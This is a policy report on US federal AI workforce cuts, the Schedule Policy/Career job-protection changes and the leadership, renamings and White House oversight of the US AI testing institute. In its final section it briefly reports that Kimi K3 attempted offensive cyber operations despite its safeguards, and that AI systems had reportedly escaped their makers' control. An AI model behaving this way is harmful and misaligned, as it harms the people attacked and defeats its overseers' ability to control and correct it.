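| General Services Administration | 18F and the technology fellowships | 13,391 | 8,467 | −36.8% |
| National Science Foundation | Funding for AI research | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% |
| Department of Commerce | NIST and the US institute | 48,804 | 41,606 | −14.7% |
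| Department of Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% |
| Department of Homeland Security | AI Corps | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| All 22 agencies | | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

The National Science Foundation quickly began reinstating the probationary employees it had dismissed, in early March 2025, but it still lost 621 people over the year and hired only 41. More than half of those who left took deferred resignation, and only four were laid off.

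Homeland Security barely shrank, yet its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost nearly 40 per cent of its workforce, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Department-wide figures therefore do not show how the department's AI Corps fared. Nor do they show what happened to the Pentagon's AI office, whose staff are a tiny fraction of the Pentagon's total.

### What happened at NIST

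Early reports greatly overestimated the dismissals at NIST. In February 2025, Axios described a list of 497 planned cuts that included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57 per cent of the staff working on semiconductor incentives and 67 per cent of those on semiconductor research. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the US institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously that some probationary staff had received verbal notice, but that officials had not made a final decision on how many would go.

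In the end NIST dismissed only 73 people that March. Of these, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices, so at most 31 came from the rest of NIST, including the US institute.

Axios's report that none of the 73 were technical staff is open to some doubt. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes the 42 as hired under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which allowed NIST to recruit scientific, engineering and professional staff. Some of them may well have been specialists. Neither outlet gives a separate number for the US institute, so one can reasonably conclude at most that it lost few people in these dismissals, and perhaps none.

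Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that NIST as a whole had lost over 700 positions by early 2026. Zhang puts the decline at 17 per cent and finds that only about 80 of those who left used deferred resignation, although the data may have missed some. No one left through a completed layoff. Apart from these 80 and the 73 people dismissed, about 550 left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a fixed term.

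NIST had also offered early retirement and buyouts. Its computer security division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and soon lost more than a fifth of them through these offers and the government-wide offer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NIST ended up losing more people than the 497 on the list, but probably rather different ones, because early retirement appeals to the longest-serving staff, while dismissing every probationer would have removed the newest recruits.

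Stine's laboratory lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory has AI programmes that work with the US institute, but the institute is a separate unit, so the figure does not measure the institute's losses. Stine said the constraints had forced his staff to concentrate on fewer things, chiefly emerging technologies and the administration's priorities. AI work may therefore have fared better than other work at NIST.

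The laboratory's staff, who check that encryption products bought by the government meet the required standard, had cut their backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said they had done so despite the departures and would have made more progress without them. The effect of losing staff is hard to see from outside when an agency's results are still improving.

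Another round of cuts came during the government shutdown of October 2025, when the Commerce Department issued layoff notices to between 440 and 600 people. Axios reported that fewer than 40 of them were at NIST, and that they worked on programmes that help manufacturers and other businesses, not on AI testing. A judge blocked the layoffs, and in November Congress cancelled notices issued since the start of October.

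Meanwhile, NIST had acting officials in several leadership posts, including director, chief counsel and chief financial officer, according to its June presentation to its advisory committee (NIST, 2025).

### How many technologists left, and how many surge recruits stayed

Nextgov/FCW found in OPM's records that 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications between 20 January and the end of 2025. After new hiring, the net loss was 17,228. Only about 450 of the departures were layoffs.

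Most of these people were not AI specialists. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, counted more than 17,000 departures in IT management and telecommunications, 8,910 of them through deferred resignation. Comparing that count with the Nextgov/FCW total suggests that at most about 2,500 of those who left were computer scientists, computer engineers or data scientists, the occupations closest to AI testing. Some of them would have left in a normal year.

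The only estimate for the surge recruits themselves is much bleaker. Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 of them, told Bennett in April 2025 that around 10 per cent were still in the federal government. That would be about 25 people. She knew the group well, but her figure is an informal estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration.

It also does not separate people who were forced out from people whose jobs were ending anyway. The 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows hired by March 2024 had one-year terms, so most would have been due to leave by spring 2025 regardless of who was president.

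Later news gives some reason to think the estimate was too low. The US Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The task force had planned for 52 AI recruits to join the corps in the summer of 2024. Two-year fellowships that began then would have ended around the time of this graduation, so a fair number of the surge's youngest recruits may have kept their jobs through the cuts. Even so, several former officials told Bennett that the new administration had quickly pushed out most surge recruits, and their agreement on this matters more than the exact share.

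### The administration's reasons

DOGE's stated aims were to modernise technology, raise productivity and eliminate waste and fraud. OPM said the hiring freeze kept resources on "core statutory responsibilities and administration priorities". The administration did not say it wanted fewer AI specialists, and in April 2025, while agencies were still losing the surge recruits, the White House budget office told them to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

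Officials later conceded some problems. Asked whether the layoffs had ever gone too far, Kupor said this was "not a surprising outcome, unfortunately", and that leaders do their best with the information they have. He added that shortages of technical skills long predated this administration. They did, and they were also Biden's reason for the hiring surge. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major failures of government systems.

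The departures could do harm without causing major failures. Nextgov/FCW reported that they had stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernisation of tax systems. The losses are consistent with a government that wanted to shrink quickly and started with the people who were easiest to remove. The AI specialists seem to have lost their jobs more because they were new or temporary than because they worked on AI.

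### Rehiring and the US Tech Force

Agencies soon had to rehire many workers to keep services running, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025). GAO could not tell how many of the 127,000 people hired in 2025 were returning to jobs they had just lost. By early 2026, the six agencies that had lost the most IT managers were all advertising IT jobs.

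The largest new effort is the US Tech Force, which the administration announced in December 2025. It recruits mainly early-career technologists and places them in agencies for two years. It initially aimed to recruit 1,000 people, and about 6,000 had applied by early 2026. In June the Pentagon opened its own recruiting effort within the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

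By mid-November 2026 the Tech Force had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (FedScoop, 2026). Kupor said the programme was going really well. He also plans separate tracks for particular departments, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). In under a year the programme has brought in about twice as many people as the AI talent surge did in its first year. But they are engineers of various kinds, not necessarily AI specialists, and they replace about 3 per cent of the net loss of technology staff in 2025.

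Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes good government, pointed out that some of the new programmes duplicate teams the administration had closed. The share of federal employees under 30, the group the Tech Force now wants to recruit, had fallen from 8.9 to 7.9 per cent. Stier also feared that the government would fill the empty posts with loyalists. The hiring totals cannot confirm or rule this out, because they do not show how agencies choose among applicants.

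Brookings also objects that career staff who dislike a change can wait for a two-year recruit to leave. It regards short tours as a useful addition to permanent technical staff but a poor substitute for them. Recruits who joined the Tech Force in 2026 will also be due to leave in 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029. Unless agencies keep some of them, the next administration will inherit none of the first cohort's experience.

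A bill introduced in the House of Representatives would make it easier to keep technology fellows by giving them a faster route into permanent federal jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). The US Digital Corps already offered its fellows such a route when the AI talent surge began, and in 2024 the task force recommended making the program permanent.

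## Removing job protection from career experts

Permanent federal jobs have been more secure than fellowships largely because agencies need a good reason to dismiss permanent employees. In June 2026 President Trump removed that protection from about 8,000 career officials by placing their posts in a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career. At NIST the change affected policy advisers, not scientists, but the same procedure could be applied to more posts later.

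### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

In 1912, Congress protected civil servants from arbitrary dismissal by requiring agencies to have cause for removing them, give written reasons and let them respond, according to Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which opposes the new category. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which followed abuses under President Nixon, built on these protections but excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Presidents used this exclusion for political appointees.

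On 21 October 2020, about two weeks before the presidential election, Trump signed an order that applied the exclusion to career officials too. Agencies would move their posts into a category called Schedule F and could then dismiss the officials at will. Trump lost, and President Biden revoked the order on 22 January 2021, before any agency had moved its staff. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the White House budget office had picked out posts to transfer, but few other agencies had submitted lists.

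In April 2024 OPM issued a regulation meant to prevent a repeat. It limited the exclusion to political appointees and let career officials keep the protections they had earned if an agency moved their posts. But a later administration can replace a regulation without Congress's approval.

Trump revived the 2020 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and renamed the category. OPM proposed a new regulation in April and received more than 40,000 comments, 94 per cent of them opposed. Commenters are not a representative sample, so the figure is evidence of strong organised opposition but only weak evidence of public opinion. OPM published the final rule on 6 February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March, replacing the 2024 regulation after less than two years. Trump did not move the first posts into the category until more than 16 months after his order.

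### How a post loses its protection

The final rule did not move anyone by itself. The president has to list each post in an executive order, as Trump first did on 3 June 2026. The text of that order, the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), also sets out how agencies put forward further posts:

1. The head of an agency decides that a career post is policy-influencing.
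2. The agency head petitions the director of OPM, with a written explanation.
3. The director recommends the post to the president.
4. The president decides whether to place it in the schedule.

Agencies had seven days to notify the people who held the posts on the June list. According to Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the change took effect on the date of the order, so an official could have lost her protection a week before she heard about it.

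OPM's final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), uses "policy-influencing" as shorthand for the wording of the 1978 exclusion. Much depends on how an agency head interprets that wording. Someone who decides which AI models the government will test is clearly making policy, but it is less clear whether someone who designs the tests is, even if ministers or regulators later rely on the results.

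An ordinary career official who has finished probation can lose her job only for reasons such as misconduct or poor work. The agency must normally give her advance notice and a chance to reply, and she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Officials in the new Schedule Policy/Career lose these rights. They also cannot appeal suspensions or demotions to the board, as McKenzie (2026) explains in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*.

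Career experts who lose job protection keep some advantages of a career post. Agencies must still fill the posts on merit, and people who came from the competitive service keep the status that helps them move to other federal jobs. The June order also created a separate bonus pool for them. An official is ineligible for severance pay if the agency's written notice gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason for her dismissal.

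OPM says the rule prohibits political patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination, and that agencies cannot use the schedule for mass layoffs. It has given agencies templates for policies on prohibited practices and for an internal grievance process. But an official who thinks her dismissal was political can no longer appeal the dismissal itself to the board, so enforcing these protections depends heavily on the agency that dismissed her.

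### Which posts Trump moved

OPM originally estimated that the schedule would cover about 50,000 people, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, but the June order covered about 8,000, or roughly 0.4 per cent. That still tripled the number of federal employees who serve at will, since the government already had about 4,000 political appointees. The administration has not ruled out adding more, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

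Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 major agencies in the order's 229-page appendix. The number of employees is higher because several can share one position description. Kupor said that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

The effect varied greatly between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, with 518 employees, transferred 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000, transferred only 81. Many of the positions concern budgets, purchasing or personnel, and the titles suggest most of their holders manage people or programmes. However, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also transferred epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists, and Bednar could not tell from the list what policy work they did.

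NIST has four position descriptions on the list, all for policy advisers or their supervisors. None of the titles is for a scientist, engineer or tester. The entries do not identify units within NIST, so some of these advisers may work with the US institute.

The list covers some people who shape or manage the government's use of AI, including the chief data and AI officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the director of the Defense Logistics Agency's AI office, and a "Special Projects Lead" in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It also covers many export policy analysts at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides who needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips abroad. Those analysts need detailed technical knowledge and would be hard to replace quickly.

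Bednar thinks the administration started with senior and supervisory posts because those gave it the best chance in court. If judges accept these transfers, it could add posts with a weaker connection to policy. This is a guess, but it fits the drop from the earlier estimate to 8,000, and the final rule would allow it. After agencies reviewed their staff, the administration may also have found that it wanted this power over fewer people than it had expected.

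### What the rule means for three specialists

The first example is a measurement scientist who has worked at NIST for ten years and now studies how reliable AI tests are. She has a permanent post in the competitive service and has finished probation. Her post is not on the June list, so NIST still needs cause to dismiss her, and she can appeal a dismissal.

Her position could change without any change in the law. If she began writing guidance that companies treat as government policy, the Commerce Department could argue that her post had become policy-influencing and ask OPM to put it forward for the new schedule. The transfers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that a scientific job title does not rule this out. For now, a reduction in force or an early-retirement offer is a more immediate threat to a NIST scientist than the new schedule.

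The second specialist is a career official who advises a cabinet secretary on AI. She reads the US institute's test results, recommends whether the department should use a model, and defends the department's policy in meetings with other agencies. Her work fits the definition well. If the president lists her post, she could recommend against a model and lose her job the next day, without any outside body examining the reason. OPM has published a sample termination notice for such cases.

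An adviser whose post is not on the list keeps her job protection, even if a colleague with the same title has lost it. The order identifies posts by position description number as well as by title, so she needs to know which description covers her job. Moving to another post in the same department could remove or restore her protection.

The third specialist tests models for the government on a two-year appointment in the excepted service. NIST has used excepted appointments for consultants, university faculty and non-citizens. Her trial period would normally last the full two years. Under federal law, most excepted-service employees gain full appeal rights only after two years of continuous service, and time on a temporary appointment of two years or less does not count towards the requirement. She may therefore leave without ever having the protection that Schedule Policy/Career removes.

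A four-year appointment, like those in the AI talent surge, would be somewhat safer. The tester could gain appeal rights for the last two years, though the new schedule could take them away. She would also have no right to another appointment, so managers who wanted her gone could wait for hers to expire.

The schedule explains little about the departures of AI specialists so far, because most of the AI talent surge recruits who lost their jobs did so in 2025, before Trump had moved any posts into it. Repealing the schedule would help advisers but would do almost nothing for testers.

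### The lawsuits

Three groups have challenged the schedule in federal court. The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump signed the January 2025 order. In February the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, sued with an association of current and retired federal employees. The third group includes the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), two other labour organisations and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. It expanded its case in March 2026 with a complaint published by Democracy Forward (2026).

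The government first argued that the cases were premature. In AFGE's original case, it told the court that the policy "may never be" enforced against the plaintiffs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. That argument became much weaker once the president listed the positions of 8,000 people.

The main dispute now is what Congress meant by the exclusion in the 1978 act. The Government Accountability Project's lawyers argue that it is a term of art for political appointees. They trace it to 1953, when President Eisenhower created Schedule C to separate political jobs from career ones and described the political jobs in similar words. The government relies on the president's long-standing power to exempt posts from civil service rules. It can also point to the wording of the exclusion, which describes the character of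 a post rather than how its holder got it. The history favours the plaintiffs, but judges who read statutes literally may side with the government, at least on the most senior advisers.

The plaintiffs also argue that career officials had a legal right to their job protection, and that the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking it away without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers this a serious argument, though he expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive than the lower courts. If only this argument succeeded, it would help current officials more than their successors, who would have accepted the jobs without protection.

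As of the latest docket entries, no court had decided these questions in either of the first two cases. The government asked the judge to dismiss the treasury union's case on 7 October 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* shows no ruling by 18 October. The government had asked for the whistleblower group's case to be dismissed in August. The plaintiffs in that case replied on 23 October, and the Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows no ruling by 29 October.

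A separate set of cases could matter more to the NIST scientist. The administration has dismissed some protected officials without using the new schedule, arguing that Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove them regardless of what Congress has enacted. In June 2026 the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to these firings. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) describes this step as reserved for the most important cases.

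Lower courts have since ruled against the administration at least twice. In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration wins on its broadest theory, it may no longer need Schedule Policy/Career, because officials outside the schedule would lose much of their protection too.

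### The case for accountability

In his January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump argued that career officials must answer to the elected president because they are unelected and exercise power he delegates to them. OPM added in its proposed rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), that many career employees use their positions to pursue their own political preferences. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for smaller government, supports the change because agencies could then act quickly on serious failures (Bannan, 2026, *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published*).

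This argument is persuasive in the case of a senior adviser. Suppose a president wins an election on a promise to speed up the government's use of AI, and the official responsible for the guidance keeps delaying it because she thinks the plan is reckless. She may be right about the risk, but voters did not elect her to decide. If removing her takes a year of hearings, she has in effect blocked a policy the president had a mandate to carry out.

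The research on presidential control of agencies found weaker evidence that this happens often. In the June 2026 order, Trump relied mainly on surveys about poor performance and misconduct. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove one for seriously inadequate work.

These figures describe a real management problem, but the schedule is a poor solution to most of it. Making a supervisor easier to dismiss does not help her dismiss an incompetent junior analyst. The order also reports that two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed underperforming managers. That finding supports the schedule better, since the list includes many managers. But if their performance is the main concern, faster hearings might address it without abolishing outside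 review.

The list also fits poorly with the claim that the target is resistance to policy. Bednar found that it leaned more towards internal management than policymaking. He suggests that its purpose is different, since control over budgets and personnel gives a president control over an agency's daily work. A supporter could accept this and still defend the list, because policies often fail when nobody provides the money or staff to carry them out.

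### The case for protection

Opponents fear that officials who can be fired at any moment will stop giving unwelcome advice. AFGE's president, Everett Kelley, predicted that employees who used to report waste and mismanagement would now be afraid to speak. For an AI adviser, that advice might be that a model the White House wants to use has failed a security test. The final rule allows quick removal for "subversion of presidential directives", a phrase quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*. Without an appeal to the board, the agency has wide freedom to decide whether a warning is honest advice or subversion.

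Kupor has said that the schedule preserves merit-based hiring and whistleblower protections, and that it holds senior officials to standards common in private-sector jobs. Others in the administration have been blunter about their aims. Before he became vice president, J.D. Vance said he would advise Trump to fire every midlevel bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". Such remarks are good evidence of what some leaders wanted, but not of how agencies have used the power.

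A court case about hiring gives better evidence. OPM had been asking applicants for federal jobs to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. According to AFGE (2026), a judge ruled on 11 September 2026 that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it for all jobs at grade GS-5 and above. OPM then replaced the question. OPM had not written it specifically for the new schedule, but the case makes OPM's assurances about loyalty tests harder to accept without an independent check.

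There is still little evidence of how agencies use the schedule itself. Bednar proposed watching for immediate and unexplained dismissals after the June order, which would confirm critics' worst fears. Their absence would be less informative, because the government has reason to be careful while the lawsuits are pending and does not need to fire advisers who keep quiet. In October, seven people affected by the schedule asked to give evidence under pseudonyms in the Government Accountability Project's case. Their request suggests that some officials fear reprisals, although seven people selected by one side in a lawsuit cannot show how common that fear is.

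It is also too early to say whether the schedule deters specialists from joining the government. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to McKenzie, but these losses came before the final rule took effect, so they are weak evidence of its effect. The US Tech Force drew thousands of applicants for its two-year jobs, so job insecurity evidently does not deter some people, especially those early in their careers who intend to leave anyway.

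The stronger concern is that people who might otherwise stay for a decade have less reason to master an insecure job, as in Gailmard and Patty's model. For AI, this applies most clearly to advisers who understand both the tests and the department that has to act on them. If an adviser is afraid to pass on a tester's warning, the tester may have no influence even if her own job is secure.

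## Directors, names and missions of the US testing institute

The US institute's first director left in February 2025, a second choice lost the post within days in April 2026, and a third resigned that July. Schedule Policy/Career does not explain this turnover. The institute changed its name in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026. It stayed inside NIST throughout, but by November 2026 its officials were also reporting informally to the White House.

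### Directors since 2024

| Dates | Head | Position | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Left about two weeks after President Trump took office |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | | |
| April 2026, for a few days at most | Collin Burns | Chosen as director; accounts differ on whether he had started | Replaced by Fall |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Director | Resigned |
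| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Acting director, while also running NIST | Still acting in November 2026 |

Kelly had overseen the institute's first agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, writing that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation", according to Insurance Journal. Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, and his plans for the institute were unclear. Such an exit is normal after a change of president.

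More unusually, it is unclear who ran the institute for the next fourteen months. A slide on leadership changes that NIST (2025) presented that June lists six acting heads, including those of a research laboratory and the office that coordinates standards, but none at the institute. The institute's first renaming and most of NIST's staff losses happened during those fourteen months. At such a time, a young body especially needs someone with the authority to defend its budget and decide which work to keep.

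### Two accounts of Burns's removal

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct the institute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative news site the Daily Signal, gave the department's account. While Burns was still going through the hiring formalities, the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

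The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of the story, he lost the job after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

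The accounts conflict on whether Burns had started the job and on who took it away from him. The department gave no reason for the decision. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave the institute, then corrected its article in a way that fits the department's claim that he had not yet started. But the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November describes a director whom the government hired and then fired within days. The Post's account is more convincing on the main point because it explains the sudden change of mind, which the department's account only reports.

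A director hired straight from a frontier developer would have to judge his former employer and its rivals. That is a reasonable objection to such a hire, but neither account mentions it. If the Post is right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular. Such objections shrink an already small pool of candidates, because Anthropic is one of the few organisations that train people to test the most capable models. The objection did not extend to all of Anthropic's products, since Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using its Mythos Preview model at the time.

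### Fall's resignation and the vacancy

Fall was a research administrator who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research. He had also been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for federal agencies. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) adds that he was senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary just before he took over the institute. The Commerce Department had replaced an outside specialist in AI with an experienced official it already employed.

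Fall resigned on 20 July. The department gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. But when the department announced Fall's appointment in April, it called him the "next Director", praised the scientific leadership he would bring, and did not say the role was temporary.

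In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain both departures. *Khanna Raises Alarm* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The evidence is weaker for Fall than for Burns. The search for a successor suggests that the department knew Fall was leaving before it told the public, but it could have known either because he had agreed to a short stay or because somebody had decided to remove him.

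Raman came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, according to NIST (2026). He had been NIST's director for three weeks when he also became acting head of the institute. The institute has a Senate-confirmed leader who controls NIST's resources, but he can give it only part of his time because he also runs an agency of well over 2,000 people.

In July the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The institute still had none in early November, and apparently none by early December. Technical work continued despite the turnover. By mid-August the institute and its British counterpart had completed a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Khanna's letter quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

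### The mission under three names

In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, published the institute's first strategy. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sets out its two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The strategy was meant to address practical gaps, such as the lack of standard measures for frontier models and underdeveloped testing methods.

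On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of the institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements it had signed with two of the leading developers.

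The accompanying mission replaced three broad goals with six tasks. The table compares it with the 2024 strategy and with the text NIST now publishes under the institute's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
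| Risks named | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Same |
| Guidance and standards | Develop and spread safety practices | Write guidelines on measuring and improving security; help industry develop voluntary standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST units | Same, but "NIST staff" replaces the named laboratory |
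| Agreements with companies | Not among the three goals, though the institute signed some that year | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Same |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among the three goals | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other US agencies | Support coordination on AI safety | Develop and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | Same |
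| Other countries | Build a global network of AI safety institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure American dominance of international standards | Same |

The three goals of 2024 and the six tasks of 2025 are not strictly comparable. The 2024 goals don't mention foreign models, for instance, but the institute may still have planned to test them. Some changes, however, are too large to be explained by the difference in format. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the 2025 tasks. Nor do public safety and individual rights, which the American National Standards Institute listed in its summary of the first strategy (ANSI, 2024). A study of whether a model treats job applicants unfairly would have fitted the 2024 mission but has no obvious place in the 2025 one.

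The word "demonstrable" also narrows the mission, because it suits dangers that a tester can show in a laboratory, such as a model that breaks into a computer network, better than dangers that may appear only in later systems. The mission does not name the loss of human control over an AI system, but the words "such as" leave room for it, and by September 2026 reports of systems escaping their makers' control had made that danger much easier to demonstrate.

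Carvao (2025) argued that the first renaming marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The lost references to rights and public safety and the new attitude to foreign governments support him, but "above all" goes too far. Four of the six tasks concern evaluations, and none directs the institute to promote American products at home. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) is closer to the text, describing a greater focus on commercial potential alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. Seven months later, the House Science Committee (2026) still described the institute as a hub of technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models.

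### The second renaming

The name changed again because Trump disliked the word "artificial". He told the United Nations that it made the technology sound fake. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The White House announced the order the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

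The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term means whatever US law already defines as AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress. The only consultation the order mentions is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

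NIST acted quickly. The day after the order, it edited *Super intelligence* (2017), a general web page on the subject that long predates the new term. The institute was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. The new name also puts innovation ahead of standards, a change that replacing "AI" with "SI" would not have required.

The institute's tasks stayed the same after the second renaming, whereas the first came with a different mission. Apart from the new term, the only change in the list of tasks is that "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory, and NIST may have made that edit before the renaming.

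### Control moves towards the White House

The largest change of 2026 was in who directed the institute's work, which the mission texts don't show. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a senior Commerce official, quoted by the news site The Information, who said that in about April Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute. Around the same time, the department chose Burns and then dropped him. If the White House did force him out, Lutnick had a good reason to involve it earlier in decisions about the institute, though nobody has confirmed that connection.

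In early June Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security that gives the government a period of access to certain models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft provided for consultation directly with NIST's director, while the signed version added the commerce secretary to the chain. Formal authority was therefore moving up within the Commerce Department while White House officials had been invited to help run the institute from outside.

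On October 4th, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job includes coordinating AI work across the government. On October 12th, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy.

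In a November Associated Press story, two former government officials said that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the institute.

Both reports rely on unnamed officials, but the October sources included people defending the plan, and the November sources knew of continuing discussions about it. The reports agree, which makes it likely that control has shifted. It is less clear whether the three officials have moved or whether an informal reporting arrangement replaced the transfer.

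The institute still formally belongs to NIST, with Raman as its acting head, but its officials now appear to have two sets of superiors. That may work while the superiors agree, but if a test produces an unwelcome result, it is unclear who decides what happens to the report. Informal instructions also leave few records, so Congress would have trouble finding out who had delayed a report or asked for changes.

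### Budget and staff

The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. That is a small budget for a body with six tasks, several of which require expensive computing and scarce specialists.

The institute's headcount is less certain. The Associated Press calls the institute "tiny" and reports departures without giving a number. As a rough estimate, if each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the entire budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. In a unit of 40 or fewer, moving three senior officials to the White House could remove most of the experienced managers at once.

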